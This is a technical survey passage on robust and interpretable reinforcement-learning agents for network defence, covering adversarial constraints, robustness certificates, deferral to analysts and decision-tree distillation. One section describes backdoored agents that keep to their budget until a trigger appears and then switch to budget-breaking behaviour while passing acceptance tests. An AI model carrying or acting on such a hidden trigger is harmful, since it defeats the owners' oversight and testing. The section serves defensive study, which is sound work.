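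The worst case for reward may also differ from the worst case for cost. For example, an intruder could be an evader or a saboteur. An evader partly escapes isolation, so isolating earns 6 points instead of 10, with the usual cost of one hour. A saboteur interferes with reconnection, so isolating earns the full 10 points but has a cost of 2 hours. Watching earns 4 points against either.

| Intruder | Average reward | Average outage |
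| --- | --- | --- |
| Evader | 4 + 2p | p |
| Saboteur | 4 + 6p | 2p |

To keep outage within 0.3 hours against both the saboteur and the evader, the defender must plan for the saboteur and set p = 0.15. Its guaranteed reward is then 4.3, which is what it earns against the evader.

A standard Lagrangian method gets this wrong because it trains against one adversary, who tries to minimise reward minus a penalty for outage. At any penalty below 4 points an hour, that adversary is the evader. Training therefore settles at a penalty of 2 points an hour and p = 0.3, where the evader causes exactly the budgeted 0.3 hours of outage. If the attacker is the saboteur instead, outage is 0.6 hours, twice the budget.

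Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, identify this problem and propose a high fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the budget. The penalties that failed in the earlier example applied to every hour of outage. In the present example, a penalty of 30 points per excess hour makes the defender isolate in about 16 per cent of alerts, slightly above the correct 15, and a higher penalty brings the rate closer to 15.

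They also give the outside influence a policy of its own. An uncertainty set is fixed in advance, but a driver may block a car because it tried to merge aggressively, and an intruder may change plans in response to the defender. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics while training the agent against such an opponent. They prove that total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation shrinks towards zero, though early episodes may break the limit. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, their agent stayed below its cost limit, while a robust agent without a constraint exceeded it after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it.

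The only other test was on a simulated pendulum. The proof doesn't transfer easily to networks. It assumes that small differences in state or action have proportionately small effects, but one wrong character in a password can change full access to none. The bound also grows exponentially with the length of an episode, which is a serious problem for a defender that has to act hundreds of times.

### What a certificate covers

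Since new attacks keep defeating trained defences, some researchers look for proofs instead. A robustness certificate is a proven minimum for an agent's performance under every observation attack up to a given size. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtains one by adding random noise to each observation before it reaches the policy, which partly drowns out a small false signal. If the total reward exceeds some level in a fraction q of noisy episodes, then under attack it does so with probability at least

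Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − B/σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, B is the size of the attack over the whole episode, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

This works better for camera images than for alerts. In the CAGE 2 defender's binary input, a single false digit at a single step has size 1. With σ = 0.5 and q = 95 per cent, the guarantee against one false digit is

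Φ(1.645 − 1/0.5) ≈ 36 per cent.

The figure is about 1 per cent against four false digits, which together have size 2. Stronger noise would improve these figures, but at σ = 0.5 the noise already moves a 0 closer to 1 than to 0 about 16 per cent of the time.

Certificates have other gaps. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) assumes that the agent uses noise in this way, that the total false signal stays within a limit, and that the attack does not change the true state. The earlier certificates it describes, including those in *CROP* (2021), cover reward or the choice of action, but not the cost that a constraint limits. A guaranteed minimum reward does not protect against the maximum-reward attack, which can raise reward while breaking the budget. In principle, the smoothing argument could also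 cover the event that outage stays within budget, and that certificate would be more useful to a constrained defender.

Li and colleagues extend certificates to owners who dislike variable results. Training agents to be moderately cautious tended to raise the certified minimum, but too much caution lowered it again.

### Backdoors in trained agents

A certificate takes the trained policy as given, but that policy may itself be compromised. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a constrained agent, or downloads one trained by somebody else. The supplier may have hidden a backdoor in the agent, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The agent normally keeps to its budget, but the trigger makes it switch to the most rewarding policy that breaks the budget. This is a tempting policy in Liu and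 colleagues' sense, so the agent's reward need not fall.

Acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal this. *SleeperNets* (2024) includes near-optimal performance on the ordinary task among the attacker's aims, because good performance suggests that training went well. If the trigger is a particular setting of 20 binary digits, only about one in a million random test inputs will contain it.

Checking the training data isn't enough either. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes backdoors that attackers add after training by altering the policy's parameters, and others that an opponent triggers with a sequence of moves. The second kind is worrying for network defence, where an intruder chooses the moves. The paper proposes a defence that uses Monte Carlo planning to sample possible futures while the agent is in use.

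Buyers can also train agents themselves, or insist on a signed copy from a supplier they trust. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the file was clean when signed. A limit enforced outside the policy is useful whatever the file contains. If separate software blocks all restores after the 50th, neither a trigger nor a false alert can push the agent past that limit, because the software counts the agent's own actions. The agent may still waste all 50 restores, or do nothing while an intruder spreads.

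### False signals on a real network

Small errors in sensor readings are a natural model of an attack on a robot, but a poor model of an attack on a network defender. If the defender observes binary digits, a cap below 1 on the change to each digit permits no false observations, while a cap of 1 permits every possible one. Limiting the number of false digits is better, but it treats all digits as equally easy to forge.

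An intruder has to produce false signals by acting on the network. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) explains that every red action in CybORG comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use. One such action is scanning for other machines, which can draw attention to a machine the intruder does not plan to take. Hiding a break-in is harder, because it usually requires control of the machine or of the system that collects its logs. An intruder who recognises a decoy can leave it alone. Such moves take time and risk discovery, and many change the network as well as the defender's view of it.

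A few well-chosen signals may be enough to misdirect the shield. In the two-host network, suppose the intruder has taken A. It suppresses A's alerts and scans B noisily enough to make B look infected. The shield then directs the agent to clean B, and the intruder moves from A to the server.

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, limits false readings to those physically possible in the current state. The equivalent for a network would be a list of the alerts an intruder could create or suppress from each machine it controls. That would be a more realistic threat model than a single ε, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

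Current simulators give agents little practice against this kind of deception. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) notes that CybORG by default always lets the blue agent observe the red agent's actions. The gaps that Emerson and colleagues found in CAGE 2 come from bugs rather than from red trying to hide. A better test would let red forge and suppress alerts, make doing so take realistic time and carry realistic risk, and measure outages as well as intrusions.

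## Incomplete knowledge, unfamiliar attackers and when to hand over

A defender can make bad decisions even when nobody falsifies its alerts. An alert may be a false alarm, an intruder may leave no trace, and a new attack may not resemble anything in the agent's training. More training helps with only some of these problems.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

| Kind | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
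| Randomness | An exploit works seven times in ten | Planning with the right odds |
| Hidden state | The intruder may already hold a server | Memory, beliefs, a closer look |
| Unfamiliarity | The intruder uses a technique that training never included | Varied training, worst-case planning, calling a person |

Randomness remains even when the defender knows everything about the present, whereas hidden state is something the defender could in principle discover. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which models attacks on industrial equipment, the hidden state is how far the attacker has got, and the defender has to infer it from network measurements.

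Unfamiliar attackers are harder to handle because the defender may have no probabilities to work with. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers an agent that has several plausible models of the world and no defensible way to say how likely each one is. Suppose one defence loses 2 points if model X is right and 50 if model Y is right, while another loses 10 either way. If X has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the first defence is better, with an average loss of 6.8. If the chance is 80 per cent, its average loss rises to 11.6 and the second defence is better. The choice depends on a probability that the agent cannot justify, so the paper's aim is to find a single policy that does well under every candidate model.

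### What one alert is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of machines are compromised, and that a monitor raises an alert on 90 per cent of compromised machines and 5 per cent of healthy ones. After an alert, the chance that the machine is compromised is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The share of flagged machines that are actually compromised is low because healthy machines are so common. Among 10,000 machines, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 compromised ones and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

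The earlier penalties determine what to do at 15 per cent. Ignoring a real intrusion loses 30 points, needlessly isolating a laptop loses 1, and needlessly isolating an important server loses 100. We now add a third option, a close inspection that always finds the truth but loses 3 points for the delay if the intrusion is real.

| Action | Expected cost, laptop | Expected cost, server |
| --- | --- | --- |
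| Ignore the alert | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Isolate now | 0.8 | 84.6 |
| Inspect, then isolate if necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Inspection is the best choice for both machines, but it stops being best for the laptop once the chance of an intrusion passes 25 per cent, because the delay then does more harm than a needless isolation.

The earlier budget of 0.3 hours of outage per alert, with an hour for each isolation, leads to the same conclusion. If the agent takes a second reading first, 81 of the 100 compromised machines and about 25 healthy ones raise another alert. Isolating only those machines uses 0.18 hours per original alert. The machines that don't raise a second alert each have a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, which is too low to justify isolating even a laptop, so the agent should leave the rest of its budget unused.

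Two alerts raise the chance to 77 per cent only if the monitor's errors are independent. If a backup program causes both alerts, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 15 per cent. The planner in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) relies on an independence assumption to compute observations efficiently.

A shield that must rule out disaster does not use these probabilities. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) combines the two approaches in a design for industrial systems. Beliefs and a safety penalty guide the agent's learning, while a separate shield always enforces the hard limits.

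### Memory and beliefs

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation loses the first alert when the next reading arrives. It can instead keep a list of recent observations, or use a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary from one step to the next. A belief-based policy uses the whole history to calculate the probability of each possible state of the system. If the model behind them is correct, those probabilities contain everything in the history that matters to the decision.

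The belief is a single number for one machine, but it covers about 1.6 million combinations for thirteen machines with three levels of access each. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes how C-POMCP, the planner that Hammar and colleagues built for CAGE 2, approximates the belief with a particle filter. The filter keeps a collection of simulated networks and favours those that fit what the defender observes. In the alert example, it might start with 1,000 copies of the machine, 10 of them compromised. After the alert, about 9 compromised copies and 50 healthy ones remain, which again gives a chance of about 15 per cent that the machine is compromised. The planner then simulates possible futures from these copies, skipping branches that its causal model rules out, and picks the action with the best average result.

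Hammar and colleagues report that this method needs about a hundredth of the computation of earlier leading methods and adapts when the network's layout changes, because it plans while the defence is running. It needs a good model, which *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) derives from the scenario's documentation, its source code and experiments in the simulator. Even a company that can document its own network doesn't have its attackers' source code.

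A belief also goes wrong when the attacker's tools improve. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, gave the CAGE 2 attacker a stealthy exploit that the monitor detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95. In the earlier example of the silent monitor, silence lowered the estimated chance of a break-in from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. Against this exploit, silence should lower it only to 9 per cent. Better memory won't fix this, because the agent remembers its observations correctly but interprets them using the old detection rate.

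### Networks and attackers that training left out

Trained defenders can lose much of their skill after small changes to the network. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested six defenders they had entered in the CAGE 2 competition. Their best entry, which combined the votes of 37 PPO policies, came second. They altered the network in three ways without retraining the defenders. The first version swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines and changed the order in which the attacker discovers other machines. The second made the same kind of swap between two enterprise servers but kept the attack route the same. The third left the machines unchanged and gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the servers.

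The table shows average scores over 100 steps for the voting defender and for a single PPO policy.

| Defender and attacker | Original | User machines exchanged | Servers exchanged | Extra routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 policies, B-line | −11.5 | −54.5 | −56.3 | −19.4 |
| 37 policies, Meander | −19.5 | −27.6 | −45.1 | −19.3 |
| One policy, B-line | −17.0 | −27.3 | −54.1 | −16.7 |
| One policy, Meander | −22.8 | −23.4 | −39.3 | −23.1 |

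The voting defender did better on the original network but clearly worse once the user machines had changed places. Voting doesn't protect against a change of network when all the policies learned on the same one. These policies had learned facts about individual machines instead of general rules. Wolk and colleagues also think the learned decoys stopped working because a decoy has to suit the machine's operating system.

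They consider the extra routes the most realistic of the three changes, since an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them. That makes the results more encouraging than the middle columns suggest. A crude rule that only restores machines stayed within a few per cent of its original score on all three altered networks, but that original score was poor, at about −184 against B-line.

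A new attacker can also cause trouble without being more effective. Wolk and colleagues changed Meander so that it could attack machines it had already taken, which wastes many of its turns. A defender that did nothing scored −794 against this weaker attacker, compared with −972 against the original. But five of the six trained defenders did worse, with the single PPO policy falling from −22.8 to −37.5. The new attacker sometimes retook machines that the defender had just cleaned, which the defenders had not learned to expect because the original Meander rarely did it. All six still scored far better than the simple baselines.

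Later work has tried to remove the dependence on one layout. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a network as a set of entities and the relations between them, so nobody has to declare the number of machines in advance. Potteiger and colleagues cite a similar approach by King and others that uses a graph neural network and maintains its performance on larger networks.

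Potteiger and colleagues address new attacker abilities by adding two actions, the stealthy exploit and a denial-of-service action, which floods a machine with traffic and can serve as a diversion. Because nobody knew the best way to use these actions, the researchers first trained attackers against existing defenders, rewarding progress through the stages of an attack. They then retrained the defenders against these attackers. The retrained defenders did significantly better against the new attackers and stayed robust against B-line and Meander. This is a sensible way to prepare for abilities that somebody has thought of, but someone must first program each one into the simulator.

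### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

An agent that can't be prepared for everything should at least detect when it faces a situation it can't handle. Neurosymbolic designs place learned policies inside a structure of explicit rules, and some switch policies when the opponent changes. Work by Samaddar and others in 2025, which Potteiger and colleagues cite, switches between CAGE 2 defence policies using a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and actions such as "if the attacker behaves like B-line, run the policy trained against B-line". Like the selector in the original competition, a switching system may have no policy that suits a new attacker, so it needs a separate check for such cases.

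One such check predicts the next observation and measures how much the real one differs from it. The designer runs the check on ordinary episodes to set an alarm threshold. If 1 per cent of ordinary steps exceed the threshold, independently of one another, 63 per cent of ordinary 100-step episodes will have at least one false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row before responding almost eliminates these false alarms, but lets a real attacker act for three steps first.

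The check also has to examine sequences, because each alert that the clumsy Meander causes is familiar and only its repeated attacks on freshly cleaned machines are unusual. The stealthy exploit is even harder to detect because it mostly produces no alerts, which is the most familiar observation.

### Starting cautiously and relaxing

Another approach is to assume the worst until the evidence rules it out. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, Choi and Li (2025) apply this to a simulated surveillance aircraft. Each location holds one of three known types of threat, but it is not known which. The aircraft can use four sensing modes, one of which is a fairly safe default when the threat is unknown.

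The planner keeps a list of credible threats for each location and chooses the action with the best worst case over that list:

max over actions of the min over credible threats of (reward now + γ × expected future value).

The planner updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. It deletes any threat whose probability falls below a low threshold, and when the most likely threat's probability passes a high threshold, it keeps only that one. Choi and Li compared this planner with one that always plans for the most likely threat and one that never deletes any threats. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps. An exposure means that the threat has detected the aircraft.

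| Planner | Total reward | Exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortens its list | 9,861 | 39 |
| Trusts the likeliest threat | −7,782 | 241 |
| Always assumes the worst | 191 | 90 |

Staying cautious throughout led to more than twice as many exposures as learning did. The cautious default mode is safest only for an aircraft that doesn't know its threat, and Choi and Li acknowledge that their set-up rewards identifying it. When they made the threats harder to tell apart, the adaptive planner still had the highest reward and the fewest exposures, but its advantage in exposures shrank, with 77 compared with 109 and 88 for the other two planners.

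They prove that the policy's true expected value is at least the planner's worst-case estimate, as long as the true threat is still on every list. An opponent can make that condition fail. Suppose there are two equally likely threats, one harmless and one dangerous, and the planner commits to one once its probability reaches 95 per cent. If the dangerous threat imitates the harmless one well enough to make each observation four times as likely under "harmless", three observations raise the probability of "harmless" to 64/65, or 98 per cent. The planner then deletes the dangerous threat and never restores it, whatever happens next.

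Restoring deleted threats to the lists would be safer against such an opponent, but Choi and Li warn that their bounds stop giving useful protection if the lists grow again. Their model also treats each threat as a fixed pattern of behaviour, with no plans of its own, and assumes that the true pattern is among those known beforehand. A network defender could use the same method for familiar kinds of intruder if it could still call for help when none of them fitted what it observed.

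### Handing a decision to a person

Deferral means handing a decision to a person because the agent's judgement is not reliable enough. It is worthwhile when the benefit of the person's better judgement outweighs the delay and the use of their time. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a server intrusion at 50 per cent. On average, ignoring the alert loses 15 points and isolating the server loses 50. The agent could instead ask an analyst who always decides correctly. If the delay loses 5 points when the intrusion is real, and the analyst's time always counts as a loss of 1, the average loss falls to 3.5. At a 1 per cent chance of intrusion, asking the analyst loses 1.05 points on average, more than the 0.3 lost by ignoring the alert.

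These calculations assume that the agent's probability is right, which is doubtful in unfamiliar cases. A deferral rule therefore needs another trigger, such as a surprising observation or a disagreement between two policies. The rule also assumes that the analyst will decide well, but an analyst with a long queue may not.

Such a queue can build quickly. An analyst who needs ten minutes per case can handle six an hour, which is enough if the agent normally defers five. If an attacker creates ten more ambiguous cases an hour, the queue grows by nine an hour. After four hours, 36 cases are waiting, and a real intrusion that joins the end of the queue waits six hours for review.

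The system also has to decide what to do with a machine while its case waits. An attacker who makes the case ambiguous gains time if the machine is left running, and can cause an outage if it is isolated. The costs given earlier suggest isolating laptops and keeping servers running under closer watch.

### Escalating when two policies disagree

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) build deferral into the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF). The system first learns a graph of causes and effects from past logs, for example that a process has to start before it can send traffic. This graph and a predefined list of investigation stages determine which steps may follow which. A mask removes the option of going straight from an initial alert to containment, so the system must gather evidence first.

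Two policies then choose among the permitted steps. The first is rewarded most for stopping threats, and the second, a sceptic, is rewarded most for preventing unjustified disruption. Zhang and colleagues call the sceptic the "Red Team", although it doesn't play the attacker. They suggest several measures of disagreement, including total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two policies give each step. If both policies choose between isolating a machine and collecting evidence, and the first isolates it with probability 0.7 and the sceptic with probability 0.2, the distance is 0.5.

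C-MADF hands over to a person when disagreement is too high or when a second score is too low. This second score is a weighted average of how clear the explanation is, how much similar experience the system has, and how confident it is. The average can be high even when one component is low. With equal weights, 0.95 for clarity, 0.95 for experience and 0.3 for confidence give 0.73, which would pass a threshold of 0.7.

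Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of normal and malicious traffic from smart devices in a laboratory. They compared it with three published intrusion detectors and with versions of itself that each lacked one part.

| System | Attacks detected | Benign cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-MADF | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the other detectors | 94.1% | 8.4% |
| C-MADF without the causal graph | 95.9% | 59.4% |
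| C-MADF without the sceptic | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the threat-stopping policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The full system did best, but the last two rows show that the sceptic on its own flagged more benign cases and detected more attacks than the threat-stopping policy, the opposite of what its reward should have produced. The combination evidently works on this data, though perhaps not for the reason its designers give.

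The share of attacks in the data matters too. C-MADF's precision was 99.7 per cent, meaning that almost all its alarms were real. Together with the rates in the table, this implies that about 85 per cent of the test cases were attacks. If only 1 per cent were, as in the alert example, the chance that an alarm was real would be

(0.01 × 0.961) / (0.01 × 0.961 + 0.99 × 0.018) ≈ 0.35.

About two in three alarms would then be false, which is much better than the single alert at 15 per cent but still a poor basis for disconnecting a power station's controllers.

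The experiment mainly tests classification, so it provides little evidence about C-MADF as a system that hands over decisions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it called a person, and they didn't study operators. Their results tables also contain no test with manipulated logs, although resisting manipulation is one of the system's main aims. They do prove that the expected number of causally invalid steps is at most ρT, where T is the length of the investigation and ρ is the largest chance of such a step at any point. If ρ is 1 per cent, a 100-step investigation would contain at most one invalid step on average. But ρ depends on the accuracy of the learned graph, which an attacker can reduce by tampering with the old logs.

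To avoid overloading analysts, Zhang and colleagues propose grouping escalations with a common cause, ranking them by risk, and limiting how many each analyst receives in a given period. Cases that look less risky would wait for a batch review. They haven't tested these ideas, and an attacker could flood the top of the ranking while keeping the real intrusion near the bottom. Reserving some of the analyst's time for randomly chosen cases would make that tactic less reliable.

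Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that both policies make. They read the same logs and use the same neural network design, so both may miss a technique that leaves no trace in those logs, and the system will then carry on without handing over to a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest building the two policies from different kinds of model. Giving them different sources of data might help more, since an exploit that escapes the host's logs may still show up in its network traffic.

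## Policies that a person can read

When an agent hands a case to an analyst, the analyst needs to know what the agent did and why. A trained neural network's decisions are hard to explain because the computation behind them is spread over thousands of parameters. An interpretable policy, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, lets a person follow each decision from input to action.

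### Interpretable, transparent, explainable, verifiable

These four words are easy to confuse, but a policy can have any one of the properties without the others.

| Property | Meaning | Case where it holds alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | A person can follow the policy from input to action | A company isolates machines by six written rules. It keeps them secret, gives staff no reasons and has no model of its network with which to prove anything |
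| Transparent | Outsiders can inspect the code and parameters | A developer publishes a network so large that nobody can follow it, account for its choices or prove anything about it |
| Explainable | Somebody can supply an account of a decision | A vendor sells a sealed network with a separate program that writes a reason for each alert |
| Verifiable | Somebody can prove that the policy has a stated property | A secret network sends its choices through a filter that blocks Restore. An auditor who sees only the filter can prove that the agent never restores a machine |

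COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is probably interpretable but not transparent. Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the program's documentation suggests people could follow the model if the company published it.

Interpretability can also mean either how easily a person can work through a single decision or how easily they can read the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves needs only about ten tests per decision, but reading every branch would take hours. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks by the first measure, but a small network could be more interpretable than a tree by the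 second.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

She also calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. Having more inputs also creates more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one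 mistake.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable one exists. Her milder proposal is to make suppliers report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. A company buying an autonomous defender could already ask for that figure.

She considers several objections. Interpretable models take more work to build, but she thinks the effort is justified when mistakes have serious consequences. Secret models also earn money for their owners, a problem she thinks only policy can address. She answers the claim that opaque models find hidden patterns by arguing that an interpretable model might find the same ones.

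Another reply is that her examples are mostly single predictions, whereas a network defender makes a long series of linked decisions. Some evidence on this comes from Kohler and colleagues, who trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. On a moon-landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong only fairly simple policies won. But on Seaquest, a game with 180 input numbers, none of the small policies succeeded.

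This doesn't refute Rudin, who denies only that the trade-off is unavoidable. A better search might still find a small policy for Seaquest. But a buyer can't assume a readable policy will be good enough without testing it.

### A four-line defender

For CAGE 2, an interpretable policy might look like this:

1. If a server shows root access, restore it.
2. Otherwise, if a machine shows an exploit, remove the intruder from it.
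3. Otherwise, if a machine shows a scan, place a decoy on it.
4. Otherwise, monitor the network.

When several machines meet the same condition, the policy picks the first in alphabetical order. This policy is only an illustration and would probably score well below the trained defenders.

Suppose the owner requires the defender to restore the operational server in any step where it shows root access. Line 1 does not guarantee this. If an enterprise server also shows root access, the policy restores that one first, because "enterprise" comes before "operational" in the alphabet. Red can then disrupt the operational server, which carries a 10-point penalty.

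Putting the operational server first in the order fixes this. Line 1 then selects that server whenever it shows root access, regardless of the other lines. This short argument covers all 4.5 quadrillion possible inputs. Testing a neural network on each of them, at a million a second, would take more than 140 years.

The rule concerns only what the alerts show, so, like a shield, it gives no protection against a break-in that the monitor misses.

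Reading the policy also reveals a fault that nobody was checking for. The Remove action fails once Red has root access. If Red has root access on a laptop that keeps showing an exploit, the policy repeats Remove at line 2 and never reaches lines 3 and 4.

### Copying a network into a tree

Writing a good policy by hand is difficult, so researchers often extract one from a trained network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It works as follows:

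1. Train a neural network, and obtain estimates Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s.
2. Let the network act for several episodes, and record each state with the network's action.
3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of the network's own choice.
4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
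5. Let the tree act, and label each state it reaches with the action that the network would have taken there.
6. Add these states to the data, repeat from step 3, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

Step 5 is included because an imperfect tree soon reaches states that the network would have avoided and so never demonstrated. Kohler and colleagues found that imitation worked less well without this step.

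The weights focus the tree's limited number of tests on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. In a routine state, the best action might lead to a future score of −10 and the worst to −11, which gives a weight of 1. When Red is about to reach the operational server, the scores might be −12 and −112, which gives a weight of 100. Even if routine states are 50 times as common, the urgent ones make up two thirds of the training set.

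A PPO defender has no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures how strongly the network's probabilities favor its chosen action, which may be a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. The researchers also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and used a solver to look for ways it could lose. The solver found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

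The network didn't make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. But the researchers repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. They had no such proof for the network.

A distilled tree may also rely on different information from the network it copies. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a PPO agent for a simulated power grid into a tree with 199 nodes. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected. An engineer who reads this tree learns only how the tree works, so the engineer should install the tree rather than the network.

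### Searching for rules directly

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. The alternative to imitation is to search directly for a good tree or program by generating candidates, running them in a simulator and keeping the best.

The number of candidates is the main difficulty. Take policies shaped like the four-line defender, in which each of the three conditions tests one of the 52 input digits and each line names one of 145 actions. There are

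(52 × 145)³ × 145 ≈ 62 trillion

of them. CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's three rules, uses theorems to rule out most candidates without trying them. It minimises

share of mistakes + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce mistakes by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Genetic programming searches such spaces without trying every program. It starts with a set of programs, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. It is not guaranteed to find the best program.

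### Behaviour trees with learned parts

A behaviour tree combines readable structure with learned components. At each step, the software runs through the tree from the top, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and fails if one fails, while a fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds.

Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, used genetic programming to find the structure of a behaviour tree. They ran the search in a simple game about stopping a fire from spreading through a ten-node network. The score favoured a clear view of the network and penalised burning nodes and large trees. The best tree scored the same as one designed by an expert.

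They then adapted the tree to CAGE 2. The adapted tree checks whether the attacker's strategy has changed, chooses between investigating, placing a decoy and removing the intruder, and carries out that choice. One neural network identifies the attacker from the last five observations. Two others, each trained against one scripted attacker, guide the response.

The researchers tested the behaviour-tree design against an attacker that begins as Meander and switches to B-line between steps 10 and 30. It averaged −19.56, compared with −32.03 for the competition winner, which identifies the attacker only at the start. Against attackers that never switched, it did slightly worse than the winner. The improvement therefore seems to come from repeatedly checking the attacker's identity, which a design without a behaviour tree could also do.

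An operator can see that this agent has changed strategy or decided to place a decoy, but its main choices still come from neural networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) notes that such agents need monitoring at every step so experts can deal with abnormal behaviour.

The later work on attackers with new abilities uses a behaviour tree for the attacker. Potteiger and colleagues specified four stages of an attack: flood at least three machines with traffic, move from the user machines to the enterprise servers, reach the operational server, and keep disrupting it. The attacker earns reward for progressing through the stages, and its policy receives the current stage as an input. Both the attacker's and the defender's policies are still neural networks.

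The table shows the share of steps, over 1,000 episodes, in which the attacker disrupted the operational server. "Ordinary" attackers trained on the CAGE 2 reward, and "staged" attackers trained with the tree. KEEP is the defender by King and others that uses a graph neural network.

| New abilities | Competition winner, ordinary | Competition winner, staged | KEEP, ordinary | KEEP, staged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
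| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

B-line and Meander never succeeded against either defender. After KEEP trained against the staged attackers, their success rate fell to 8 per cent with the stealthy exploit alone and to zero in the other cases. With both new abilities in use, KEEP's score improved from −894 to −40, but its score against B-line fell from about −15 to −21. These tests used the same attackers as the retraining, so they don't show how KEEP would perform against new ones.

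### Trees that describe a shield

A shield's table of permitted actions can be as hard to read as the agent it restrains, because the table gives no reasons. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that converting the table into a single decision tree often produces a tree too large to be useful. The tree grows large because a shield permits a set of actions in each state, whereas a policy picks only one. With five actions there are 32 possible sets, and the tree has to separate states whose sets differ.

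Their solution is a hierarchy of smaller trees. The two-host network from earlier, in which hosts A and B both link to server S, shows how it works when the defender is about to move:

| Level | What it describes | Two-host network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How risky the state is | Both hosts clean: safe. One host taken: critical. Both taken: dangerous. S taken: unsafe |
| 2 | Which actions the shield permits | If A is taken, only cleaning A |
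| 3 | What happens after a forbidden action | The defender waits, and the attacker moves from A to S |

In a safe state, the shield permits every action. In a critical state, some actions are too risky, and in a dangerous state, all of them are. Level 3 assumes that the agent takes the safest available action at every later step, so it shows that the forbidden action was already too risky.

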